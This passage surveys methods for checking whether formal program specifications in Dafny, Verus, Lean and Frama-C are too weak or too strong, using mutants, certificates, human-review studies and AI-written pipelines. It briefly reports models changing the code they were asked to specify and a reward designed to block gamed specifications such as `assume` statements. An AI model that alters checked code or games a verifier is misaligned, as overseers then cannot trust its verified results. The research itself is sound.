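| [] | -1 | 99 |

A specification that assumes a non-empty array and requires a result no smaller than any element rejects only the altered output 3. A better one drops the assumption and also requires that the result for a non-empty array be one of its elements. It rejects the first three altered outputs but still accepts 99 for the empty array. Dafny can verify the program against both.

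The reward adds up to at most 1. The model gets 0.05 if its answer contains usable Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if it verifies. If the code verifies, the model also gets 0.50 times the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Any answer that contains `ensures true`, `requires false` or an `assume` statement gets nothing.

The improvement was consistent but started from a low level. On 232 programs held out from training, a model with 7 billion parameters could verify 16.8% within eight attempts, up from 11.2%. Its specifications rejected 27.0% of altered outputs, up from 21.4%. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers dropped the reward for verification and kept the reward for rejecting outputs. The model then wrote stricter specifications that rejected more altered outputs than before the training, but Dafny could verify even fewer programs.

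SpecRL labels an output as wrong if the program did not produce it, so its labels are only as reliable as the program. If the program were the defective search, SpecRL would record 2 as the correct output for k = 20. The right answer, 1, could then appear among the altered outputs, in which case the model would receive a higher reward for a specification that rejects 1.

### Tests that the verifier has to prove

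Faria and colleagues used the verifier itself to test specifications. A test for leftmost search would look like this:

```
var a := new int[] [10, 20, 20, 20, 30];
var pos := Search(a, 20);
assert pos == 1;
```

Dafny does not run this code. It tries to prove the assertion from the contract of `Search`, without using the body. If the contract allows any position that holds k, the proof fails, because 2 and 3 also fit the contract. In general, the assertion is provable only if

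$$Q(x, y) \Rightarrow y \in Y \quad \text{for every output } y,$$

where $Q$ is the postcondition, $x$ is the input in the test and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. One assertion therefore deals with all the wrong outputs for an input at once, whereas Verus-SpecGym and Lahiri's measure try them one at a time. The disadvantage is that a proof can also fail for lack of a helping step.

A postcondition that is too strong easily passes such a test. One of the programs searches an unsorted array and is allowed to return any match. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that requires the first match. The program happens to return the first match, so Dafny verified it, and the ordinary tests also passed. A *negative test*, an assertion that Dafny should fail to prove, exposed the fault. When the program searches for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], indices 0 and 3 are both right, so Dafny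 should not be able to prove from a correct contract that the result is 0.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that Dafny could verify for 98.2% of the 110 programs within eight rounds of repair. The researchers also examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven of them, Dafny verified the program and only the test assertions revealed that the postcondition was too weak, so anyone who looked only at verifier acceptance would have been misled.

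A manual comparison with contracts written by experts found four remaining faults: one postcondition that was too strong and three preconditions that were too weak. Negative tests caught all four, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them. Faria and colleagues conclude that the tests are highly effective, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the models could see the ordinary tests while writing the contracts, and all four faults had passed those tests.

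### Altering the program or the specification

Researchers can check a specification even without tests by looking for a wrong program that satisfies it. Silva and colleagues recount an example from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the program did so. Researchers studying the system switched off the code that recognizes repeated requests, and the faulty version still passed verification.

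MutDafny automates this search. It takes a verified program, makes 40 kinds of small change to the code, and runs the verifier on each changed version, or mutant, with the specification unchanged. If a mutant still verifies, the specification may be too weak. Suppose a correct leftmost search has a contract that lacks the last `ensures` clause. A mutant that returns as soon as it finds k would still verify, which would point to the missing requirement.

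A mutant that verifies suggests that the specification is too weak, but it may instead behave exactly like the original program, so a person has to check each one. In one set of 324 methods that Silva and colleagues examined, 72 had specifications that allow only one output for each input. Any mutant of these methods that verified had to behave like the original, and such mutants turned up for 61 of the 72. The opposite error can also occur, when a mutant fails to verify even though the postcondition allows its behavior, because the loop invariants written for the original program no longer fit.

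IronSpec combines simple sanity checks and proofs with changes to the specification itself. According to Silva and colleagues, it found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify. In the search task, for example, if a program still verifies after someone adds the requirement that the match be leftmost, the original specification guaranteed less than the program does. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. For a library function that should return any match, the weaker guarantee is intentional.

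### Certifying how many outputs a specification allows

DafnyCert replaces hints with evidence that anyone can check again in Dafny. For an input $x$ and a postcondition $Q$, let

$$A(x) = \{\,y : Q(x, y)\,\}$$

be the set of outputs that the specification allows. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every admitted input, and *weak* if it contains more than one for some admitted input. A strong specification in this sense need not be too strong. A contract that allows only the leftmost match is strong, and it is adequate if the task asks for the leftmost match but too strong if the task asks for any match.

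To certify that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short method that calls the program twice on the same input, and Dafny has to prove that the two results are equal. Since Dafny uses only the contract at each call, the proof succeeds only if the contract allows just one output for each input. A certificate of weakness is a second program that satisfies the same contract, plus an input on which the two programs return different outputs. For the contract that allows any match, the defective search and a correct leftmost search would provide such a certificate with the example array and k = 20, because the defective search returns 2 and the leftmost search returns 1.

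DafnyCert first tries to prove that a specification is strong. If that fails, it generates mutants with a modified version of MutDafny, keeps those that verify, and runs them on up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. One program in the collection calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, but a benchmark had labeled the specification strong. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it, although the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

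The researchers applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 91.3% of them automatically. An AI agent produced certificates for 336 of the remaining methods, and the researchers wrote the other four by hand. The same checking program accepted all of them, so nobody has to trust the agent. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. One of the benchmarks was built by deliberately prompting a language model for weak specifications as well as strong ones, so the 85% that were weak is not an estimate for specifications in general.

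The benchmarks' own labels turned out to be unreliable:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Labeled strong but certified weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeriEquivBench, files with one method | The step of the AI process that produced the specification | 252 of 359 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | Human reviewers | 19 of the 218 methods in the benchmark |

The labels in VeriEquivBench recorded what the language model was supposed to produce, and nobody had checked whether it did. The human labels were much better but still contained errors, though these are errors only if the task has a single right answer. The human reviewers had judged whether the specification matched the task, while DafnyCert determines how many outputs the specification allows.

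A strong specification can also require the wrong output. A contract for the rightmost match is strong, but the answer it requires is wrong for leftmost search whenever k repeats. Silva and colleagues found one such case in Dafny-Synthesis. The specification allowed only one behavior, which differed from the one in the task description, so the reviewers were right to label it weak in their sense of the word.

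A faulty precondition can also make DafnyCert's result misleading. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing array, even a postcondition that accepts any match allows only one output, so DafnyCert could certify the specification as strong.

### Where the labels come from

A critic might object that a contract for the search program is too weak because it allows any position that holds k. DafnyCert can confirm that the contract allows more than one output, and a simple program can list 1, 2 and 3 as the allowed outputs for k = 20. Neither result shows that 2 and 3 are wrong. To show that, the judge needs a label, which a test oracle supplies.

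The other methods get their labels from different sources. Verus-SpecGym relies on the contest website. Lahiri's measure relies on the correct input-output pairs in a test suite and assumes that most altered outputs are wrong. Faria and colleagues wrote the expected results into their tests. SpecRL takes its labels from the program, so it can show whether a specification describes the program closely but not whether the program does what anyone wanted. MutDafny's surviving mutants have the same limitation, because they show that the specification permits other behavior but a person has to decide whether that behavior is acceptable.

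The oracle problem therefore returns in a smaller form. The specification covers every sorted array, but the judge may need to decide only whether 2 is a right output for one array of five elements. If it is not, that one case shows that the specification is too weak. Showing that a specification is adequate is much harder, because the specification can agree with every case labeled so far and still be wrong on the next one.

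## Human review of specifications in Dafny and Verus

Someone who reads a specification can compare all of it with the task, whereas a test checks only one case. Several of the testing methods also depend on a reader, for example to decide whether a surviving mutant is wrong. So it matters how much a reviewer has to read and how often reviewers notice faults.

### What a reviewer has to read

Before trusting a verified program, a reviewer has to read:

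- the contract of the top-level method, the one that users or other programs call
- every definition that the contract uses, and every definition that those use in turn
- every statement that the verifier accepted without proof

The definitions matter because a contract can look right when one of them is wrong. Here is a Dafny contract for leftmost search that uses two named conditions:

```
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)
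  reads a
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j] }

predicate FirstMatch(a: array<int>, k: int, pos: int)
  reads a
{ 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k }

method Search(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures pos == -1 ==> k !in a[..]
  ensures pos != -1 ==> FirstMatch(a, k, pos)
```

The defective search satisfies the contract of `Search` because `FirstMatch`, despite its name, requires only that the position hold k. The contract still reads like a correct description of the task.

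Statements accepted without proof can appear anywhere in a program, including inside a lemma that nobody would otherwise read. These are the main ones:

| Construct | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `assume` (Dafny and Verus), `admit` (Verus) | The verifier accepts a claim without proof |
| `external_body` (Verus) | Verus trusts a function's contract without checking its body |
| `assume_specification` (Verus) | Verus trusts a contract that someone has written for an existing function, such as one from a library |
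| `{:axiom}` (Dafny) | Marks a claim that Dafny takes as given |

When several elements match, the binary search in Rust's standard library may return any of them. If a programmer uses `assume_specification` in Verus to state that it returns the leftmost match, Verus will accept this false claim, and proofs that rely on it can succeed.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verified Rust programs, rules out such statements by running Verus with the option `--no-cheating`, which forbids all four of the Verus constructs above. Large systems can rarely avoid trusted statements altogether, because they call code that the verifier cannot check. The reviewer then has to compare each trusted statement with what the outside code does.

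### What a reviewer can skip

A reviewer can skip the program's body, the loop invariants, the intermediate assertions and the proofs of lemmas, because the verifier checks them. The reviewer can also skip the contracts of internal methods if the verifier has checked those methods.

This applies only to what the contract covers. A contract for leftmost search doesn't normally specify running time, so a verified search could still be far too slow. The reviewer also has to check that the verifier used the specification they read. Xie and colleagues asked AI models to add a proof to a finished program, and rejected any answer that changed the specification or the code.

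The amount of reading this saves varies a lot. Two systems from Amazon give an idea of the sizes in industrial software. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a language for rules about who may access what. Its specification is a simple, readable program in the language Lean, which they call a model. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe the engine that decides whether to allow requests to Amazon's cloud services, which they rewrote in Dafny. The table gives sizes in lines:

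| | Specification | Code | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriContest, median problem | 26 | 33 | 94 |
| Cedar | 1,673 | 15,693 | 5,714 |
| Amazon's authorization engine | 11,570 together with proofs | 2,751 | counted with the specification |

For a typical VeriContest problem, the specification is nearly as long as the code, so reviewing only the specification saves little reading. The reviewer still benefits from not having to work out why the algorithm is correct. Cedar's production code is about nine times as long as its specification, or about seven times without the 4,114-line parser, which the specification leaves out.

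The authorization engine also relies on 1,557 lines that describe the Java library to Dafny, which accepts them as axioms. These lines are more than half as long as the engine's own code, and an error in them could invalidate the proofs.

### Programmers judging assertions

A short specification helps only if readers notice its mistakes. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether readers do so with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a docstring and a postcondition that a language model had written as a Python assertion, and judged whether the postcondition correctly described the function's behavior. The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

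The participants recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

These rates make approval weak evidence. Suppose 10% of all postconditions are incorrect. The participants approved 51% of the incorrect ones and 73.9% of the correct ones, so the share of approved postconditions that are incorrect would be

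$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.51}{0.1 \times 0.51 + 0.9 \times 0.739} \approx 0.07.$$

The review would reduce the error rate only from 10% to 7%. Among the rejected postconditions, only about 17% would really be incorrect.

The largest difference was for a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. Its incorrect postcondition requires the result, `ret`, to equal

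```
sorted([value for value in l1
        if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. But the expression keeps both 1s from the first list, giving [1, 1], so the assertion rejects the correct result. Only 10% of participants who saw this postcondition noticed that it was incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it.

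Comments in ordinary language brought no overall benefit, even when they described the postcondition exactly, although the researchers had expected them to help. Comments that left out part of the postcondition were worse than exact ones. Participants judged 54.3% of the postconditions correctly with incomplete comments, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but participants were significantly more confident with incomplete comments than with none.

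Participants also took longer to notice a fault, averaging 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a postcondition and 97 seconds when they wrongly approved one. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. When they judged a postcondition incorrect, they had usually worked through an input and output that it would reject. They mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, so someone who suspects nothing may never try such an example.

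### What the experiment does not measure

Kaufman and colleagues counted a postcondition as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct output. In the terms used here, they tested whether people notice that a postcondition is too strong. In one of their examples, a function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote a postcondition whose only requirement is that the list contain two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold when the function returns true. This postcondition is too weak because it accepts the answer false for every list. It is also too strong because it ignores pairs of equal numbers at different positions, so it rejects the correct answer, true, for the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5. Only the second fault made a postcondition incorrect in this experiment, so one that never checked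 the answer false could still count as correct.

The experiment left out postconditions that are too weak, which are more dangerous for verified programs than ones that are too strong. A wrong program can verify against a weak postcondition, and nothing draws attention to the problem. A postcondition that is too strong but not too weak accepts only correct outputs, so a program that verifies against it is still correct on the inputs covered. A correct program may fail to verify, but then someone will look for the reason.

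Participants rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, the researchers compared these ratings with the number of mutants (faulty versions of the function) that each postcondition could detect. The rank correlation was 0.18. The researchers take this as a sign that developers intuitively understand completeness, but a correlation this low leaves most of the differences between postconditions unexplained. It also gives little evidence about whether a reader would notice a particular missing clause.

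The participants also had to assume that the function they saw was correct. A reviewer who doubts the program can't assume this and has to rely on the task description. On the other hand, the participants spent only about two minutes on each question, could not run anything and were not specialists in formal specifications. The comparison between correct and incorrect postconditions was exploratory, since the researchers designed the experiment to study comments.

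### The signal temporal logic experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on a different kind of specification. Signal temporal logic describes how a system must behave over time, for example that a robot must stay away from an obstacle for the next 20 seconds. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to choose between three answers:

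- every plan that meets the specification wins the game
- no plan can meet the specification
- some plans that meet the specification lose

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant.

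The participants were biased toward approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader of the search contract above could make the same mistake by checking that it accepts position 1 for k = 20 but not whether it also accepts position 2.

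Presentation made no significant difference, although participants said they preferred the version that translated all symbols into English. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident when right and when wrong.

This experiment tests whether people notice that a specification is too weak, since a specification that permits a losing plan allows something nobody intended. But the task differs from reviewing a Dafny or Verus contract. A contract for a single function relates an input to an output, while these specifications restrict every step of a plan. The participants also had to imagine the plans a specification allowed and work out whether each would win, whereas a reviewer can often compare a contract with the task description clause by clause. Most participants also had no background in formal methods and received only a short introduction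 to the notation. The 45% score therefore does not estimate how well a Dafny programmer reads contracts.

Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of trained readers. In one, students in a course on specification correctly interpreted symbols of Z, an older specification language, 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Implications are common in Dafny contracts, and all but one of the `ensures` clauses discussed so far for leftmost search are implications or contain one. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z often used everyday reasoning instead of logic, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

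Research on users of verification languages has mostly dealt with difficulties other than reviewing specifications. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) recorded the edits and verifier runs of F* and Verus experts as they worked on proofs. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) examined Dafny and other languages through earlier literature, Stack Overflow questions and a user study. Neither paper measured how often readers notice a wrong contract.

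### Expert review of Verus specifications

The most direct evidence on Verus contracts comes from VeriContest, a set of 1,006 problems from two programming websites. Experts wrote 91 of the specifications, and an AI agent wrote the rest. At least two of six experts independently reviewed each problem. Review took about seven minutes per problem.

After this review, Xie and colleagues translated 854 of the postconditions into ordinary Rust code and ran them on wrong outputs. The other 152 contained conditions that their tool could not translate, so two experts reviewed them by hand. In total, the checks led to 132 corrected specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark:

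| Check | Specifications corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Expert review of the AI agent's work | 45 |
| Running postconditions on wrong outputs | 60 |
| Manual review of postconditions that could not run | 13 |
| Review of preconditions by two experts | 14 |

The 60 postconditions in the second row had passed expert review. They make up 7.0% of the postconditions the researchers could run, so even experienced reviewers missed a substantial number of weak postconditions.

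One of these was for a task much like leftmost search. The program has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or -1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each result to be either -1 or non-negative, and accepted the output [-9, -8]. The contract for leftmost search would have the same gap if its last line began with `pos >= 0` instead of `pos != -1`. One clause would then apply only to -1 and the other only to positions from 0 upwards, so neither would rule out -9. A reader who thinks only of sensible outputs will probably miss this.

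In another task, the program has to work out how many burgers of two sizes would use up all the tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if this is impossible. The original postcondition required only that a solution exist if the result has two entries, so it also accepted an empty list when there was a solution. The two reviewers disagreed about this specification, then replaced the one-way implication with "if and only if".

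Disagreement turned out to be a good sign of a fault. The numbers of faults in the next table follow from the counts that Xie and colleagues report:

| What two experts reviewed | Agreed | Faults among these | Disagreed | Faults among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 152 postconditions that could not run | 131 (86.2%) | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| 1,006 preconditions | 993 (98.7%) | 1 | 13 | 13 |

High agreement does not show that the reviewers were accurate. Most of the specifications were right, so two people who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. If both missed the same fault, it does not appear in the table. Still, a third look is worthwhile when two independent reviewers disagree, and debaters could use these disagreements to decide which clauses to examine.

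### Expert review of Lean specifications

In VeriContest, tests caught faults that reviewers had missed. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, found that reviewers can also catch faults that tests miss. They had AI models write specifications and programs in Lean, then kept only those that passed a fixed set of tests and satisfied AI judges. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the problems without AI help, comparing each part with the task description. An error counted only if the reviewer could give a test case that exposed it and a corrected version that passed the existing tests.

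The researchers confirmed errors in 22 of the 300 problems (7.3%), 21 through this review and one while proving a program correct. The 23 faulty parts were ten postconditions, three preconditions and ten programs. As in VeriContest, nobody knows how many errors remain, because neither team planted known faults to see what share the reviewers would find.

Each of these specifications has two versions of the postcondition. One states what a correct answer is, and the other is a version that a computer can run on tests. The researchers also tried to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input. Counting the errors that these attempts exposed, they report 14 specification errors:

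| How the error came to light | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Human review only | 9 |
| Human review and an attempted proof | 3 |
| An attempted proof only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, the proof had succeeded because both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the task. These cases are the strongest argument for human review, since no proof about the specification alone could have exposed the errors.

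The two errors that the reviewer missed show where reading is weak. One postcondition had the form

$$\forall i,\; i < n \rightarrow A \leftrightarrow B.$$

Lean groups this as $(i < n \rightarrow A) \leftrightarrow B$, though a reader would probably take it to mean that A and B are equivalent for every i below n. For any i that is not below n, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so B would have to be true as well. The postcondition therefore rejected every output. Running it on one correct answer would have revealed this fault, but the tests ran only the other version.

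Two reviewers also examined 100 specifications that were written by models the team had trained and had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, in each case because the precondition admitted inputs that the task excludes, for example by leaving out a guarantee that the answer fits into a 32-bit integer. All the postconditions were right. The reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that both examined, including two with errors.

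### How Amazon checked two specifications

In both the Cedar and authorization engine projects, the engineers wrote an executable specification. Besides reading it, they proved general statements about it and compared it with another program.

Cedar's specification fits this approach because its central rule is short. A request succeeds if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the specification, including that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one and that Cedar refuses requests by default. Each property is a single claim that a user would recognize, so it is easier to check against the intended behavior than the full specification is. While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in Cedar's policy validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them.

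Cedar's developers test the production Rust code against the specification instead of proving that the code meets it. They generate millions of random inputs and run both the code and the specification on them, for six hours a day per test. These comparisons found ten bugs. Tests of general properties, such as whether Cedar can print a policy and read it back unchanged, found another 11.

When the Rust code and its specification disagree, either may be wrong. According to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), the summary of a conference talk, the team sometimes treated the Rust code as the standard and used it to check an earlier specification in Dafny before attempting proofs. They found dozens of bugs in total, some in the specification and some in the code.

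The new authorization engine had to behave exactly like the old one, so Chakarov and colleagues wrote the specification by studying the old engine's code and documentation. They then proved 52 statements that they expected to be true of the specification. One formalizes the public documentation's rule that an explicit refusal overrides any permission. They also ran the specification on the old engine's tests and on generated requests.

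During 2023, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, gradually increasing the share from 0.1% to 100%. The comparison revealed unusual cases in which the specification did not match the old engine's behavior, and which the team had not found through careful reading, 52 proved statements and extensive testing. The team went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on $10^{15}$ requests, and the new engine went into service in 2024.

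This comparison tested the specification because the old engine's behavior was, by definition, the intended behavior. A team writing a new program usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

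## Specifications written by AI and checked by AI

Expert review takes minutes per specification and still misses faults. Language models can write and read specifications much faster, so researchers have built pipelines in which models do both jobs. Such a pipeline usually has four steps:

| Step | Done by | Basis for trusting the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the request into a specification | A language model | The model's reading of the request |
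| Write a program and a proof | The same model or another | None until the next step |
| Check the program against the specification | A verifier | A proof for every input the precondition admits |
| Judge whether the specification fits the request | A model, sometimes the one that wrote it | The model's reading of both texts |

Suppose someone wants the leftmost match but asks only for a program that "finds k in a sorted array". The first model takes this to mean any match and writes the weak Dafny contract. The second writes the defective search, and Dafny verifies it. The judging model accepts the contract because it fits the wording of the request. Every step succeeds, even though the model that wrote the contract and the model that judged it misread the request in the same way.

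### Accepted specifications that leave out behavior

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared tools and model prompts that write specifications for Java methods. OpenJML accepted 14,936 of these specifications, but 22.7% of those had no postcondition. The share ranged from 2.6% for one family of prompts to 35.7% for another. In 5.6% of the accepted cases, the model had changed the code it was supposed to specify.

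One method should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. OpenJML accepted a specification whose postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition is too weak and the precondition too strong, but the verifier's acceptance reveals neither problem.

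Misu and colleagues give the precondition and the postcondition separate scores for being too weak and for being too strong. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. When coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, received these scores as feedback, they wrote specifications that met both criteria for more tasks, as measured on tests the agents had not seen.

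### VerusEval's four implications

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared generated Verus contracts with reference contracts. They ran 18 combinations of workflow, model and prompt on 762 tasks, which produced 13,716 artifacts, each a file with a program, a generated contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, of which 7,081 contained the function the task was about.

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the generated precondition and postcondition, and $P_0$ and $Q_0$ those of the reference. The researchers asked Verus to prove four implications. The examples assume that the reference describes leftmost search:

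| Implication | What it means if the implication is false | Example of a generated condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $P_0 \Rightarrow P$ | The generated precondition excludes an input that the reference admits | The array is strictly increasing |
| $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$ | The generated postcondition allows an output that the reference rejects | The output is any position that holds k, or -1 if k is absent |
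| $P \Rightarrow P_0$ | The generated precondition admits an input that the reference excludes | The array has the stated length |
| $Q_0 \Rightarrow Q$ | The generated postcondition rejects an output that the reference allows | The output is a position that holds k, never -1 |

If Verus proves all four, the two contracts are equivalent. Two further checks looked for vacuous contracts and ran the contracts on a collection of 11,641 right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. The accepted artifacts fared as follows:

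| Result of the three checks | Accepted artifacts |
| --- | --- |
| Passed all three | 2,995 (42.3%) |
| Flagged by at least one | 3,790 (53.5%) |
| Not flagged, but at least one check incomplete | 296 (4.2%) |

The input-output cases alone flagged 23.6% of the accepted artifacts. Of the 4,749 that passed every available case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

#### When a proof attempt fails

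Two contracts may be equivalent even if an attempt to prove an implication between them fails, just as a correct program may fail to verify. The implications for postconditions also cover inputs that both preconditions exclude, so an implication can be false even if the contracts agree on every valid input.

For example, one postcondition for leftmost search might require that no earlier position hold k, and another that the element just before the match, if any, be smaller than k. The two are equivalent on sorted arrays. But on the unsorted array [20, 10, 20] with k = 20, the second accepts position 2 and the first rejects it. Verus would therefore fail to prove them equivalent, although a user who supplies only sorted arrays could not notice a difference.

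Of the 3,790 flagged artifacts, 44.7% had either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was vacuous. For another 55.0%, the only evidence was that Verus had not found a proof. So about 24% of all accepted artifacts had a confirmed problem relative to the reference, and about 29% were flagged only because of failed proofs.

#### What the input-output cases missed

To test what the input-output cases could detect, the VerusEval team altered contracts in known ways and kept 943 that Verus still accepted. The cases exposed 82% of the changes but none of the 72 that made a postcondition stronger. They missed these because the correct outputs came from running the reference program, which already satisfied the stronger postconditions. In the study by Faria and colleagues, ordinary tests missed an overly strict search contract for the same reason.

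A language model that scored the contracts alongside the program gave accepted artifacts an average of 0.93 out of 1 for consistency, but Verus could prove only 46.8% of those artifacts equivalent to their references. The two figures measure different things, since an unproved contract may still be correct, but an average score of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the contracts are correct.

#### Faults in the references

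The references were themselves a source of error. In 42.5% of the flagged artifacts, Verus had proved the generated contract at least as strong as the reference, and only implications in the other direction had failed. Such a contract may be too strong, or the reference may be too weak. The researchers used warning signs such as the same difference recurring across several models to select 61 of the 762 references for review. Two judges and then a domain expert found 36 candidate defects:

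| Kind of defect | References |
| --- | --- |
| A missing guarantee | 20 |
| A wrong condition | 7 |
| A vacuous contract | 6 |
| A property that a Verus contract cannot express | 3 |

The 61 references were the most suspicious ones, so this does not mean that more than half of all the references are faulty. The defects are only candidates because the reviewers compared each reference with its program rather than with the original task. One reference, for finding the smallest element of an array, did not require the result to be in the array. Eleven generated contracts from five models all required it. After the researchers added the requirement to the reference, Verus proved ten of the eleven contracts equivalent to it.

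### Specifications written next to faulty code

VerusEval used programs that satisfied their references, but in a dispute nobody yet knows whether the program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this situation with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests. Three models each received the task description and a program, without any indication of whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications for the verifier Frama-C. A program should verify against a faithful specification only if the program is correct.

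Correct programs verified in 277 of 1,500 attempts (18.5%), and incorrect ones in 185 of 2,709 (6.8%). If half of the programs in a dispute are correct, the probability that a verified one is correct would be

$$\frac{0.185}{0.185 + 0.068} \approx 0.73.$$

The same calculation gives 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Verifier acceptance is therefore useful evidence here, but much weaker than people usually expect from a proof. Of the 185 specifications that let a wrong program through, about 111 described the program's fault as if it were intended, and about 74 were too weak to exclude it. The split is approximate because the researchers classified the specifications automatically with test cases, and this method agreed only moderately with human labels.

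A rejection is even weaker evidence about the program. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification faithful to the task. The rest received specifications that were malformed, described the wrong behavior, allowed the fault, or could not be classified.

One correct program computes the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula $2n(n-1)+1$. The task defines each size of the figure by adding a layer of cells to the previous one. When GPT-5.5 was given both the task and the program, it wrote a recursive specification, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matched it. Given only the program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. This second proof is almost no evidence that the program is correct, because it would have succeeded just as easily with a wrong formula. Across all three models, leaving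 out the task raised the share of correct programs that verified from 18.5% to 22.7%.

The researchers also tried a longer procedure in which a model works out the conditions from the task alone, then writes a specification and revises it using the verifier's messages. A model acting as judge decides when to stop, and may do so even if verification fails. This procedure raised the share of correct programs that verified to 24.3%, and the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification from 25.0% to 29.5%. But for GPT-5.5, the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification peaked after the first revision and then fell. A faulty program must fail verification against a faithful specification, and the judge could not reliably distinguish such a failure from one that called for another revision.

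An informal method did much better at judging whether programs were correct. In HoarePrompt, a model describes in ordinary language what must be true at each point of a program and then gives a verdict. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on correct and on incorrect programs) was 79% on a subset of 557 programs, averaged over the three models. The best formal method scored 27%, which is worse than guessing. But the formal methods got credit for rejecting a wrong program only when the specification was faithful. If every rejection counts, the figures above give the basic formal method about 56%, still far behind, mainly because so few correct programs pass verification. The models ran without extended reasoning, so current pipelines may do better.

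### Two models reading the same text

A pipeline could guard against misreading a request by having two models interpret it separately. If the second model's program verifies against the first model's specification, their interpretations seem to agree. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested this on clinical trial eligibility rules, such as limits on age or body mass index.

In the first design, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the trial document. Dafny verified the program on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This did not test whether the models could interpret the document correctly, because neither had to. If the list had given the minimum age as 16 instead of 18, both models would have used 16, and Dafny would have accepted the result.

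In the second design, both models read the original text. One model, the specifier, wrote a Dafny predicate, `MatchSpec`, that states who is eligible. The other, the implementer, saw only the names and types of the predicate's parameters, not its body. It wrote a method whose result had to equal that of `MatchSpec` for every patient. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the method verified for 54 of the 91 documents that Maji could evaluate, or 59.3%. The table gives the results for all four pairings on the 96 documents. A gap means that one model included a condition the other left out, and a contradiction means that they gave incompatible limits for the same quantity.

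| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Gap | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
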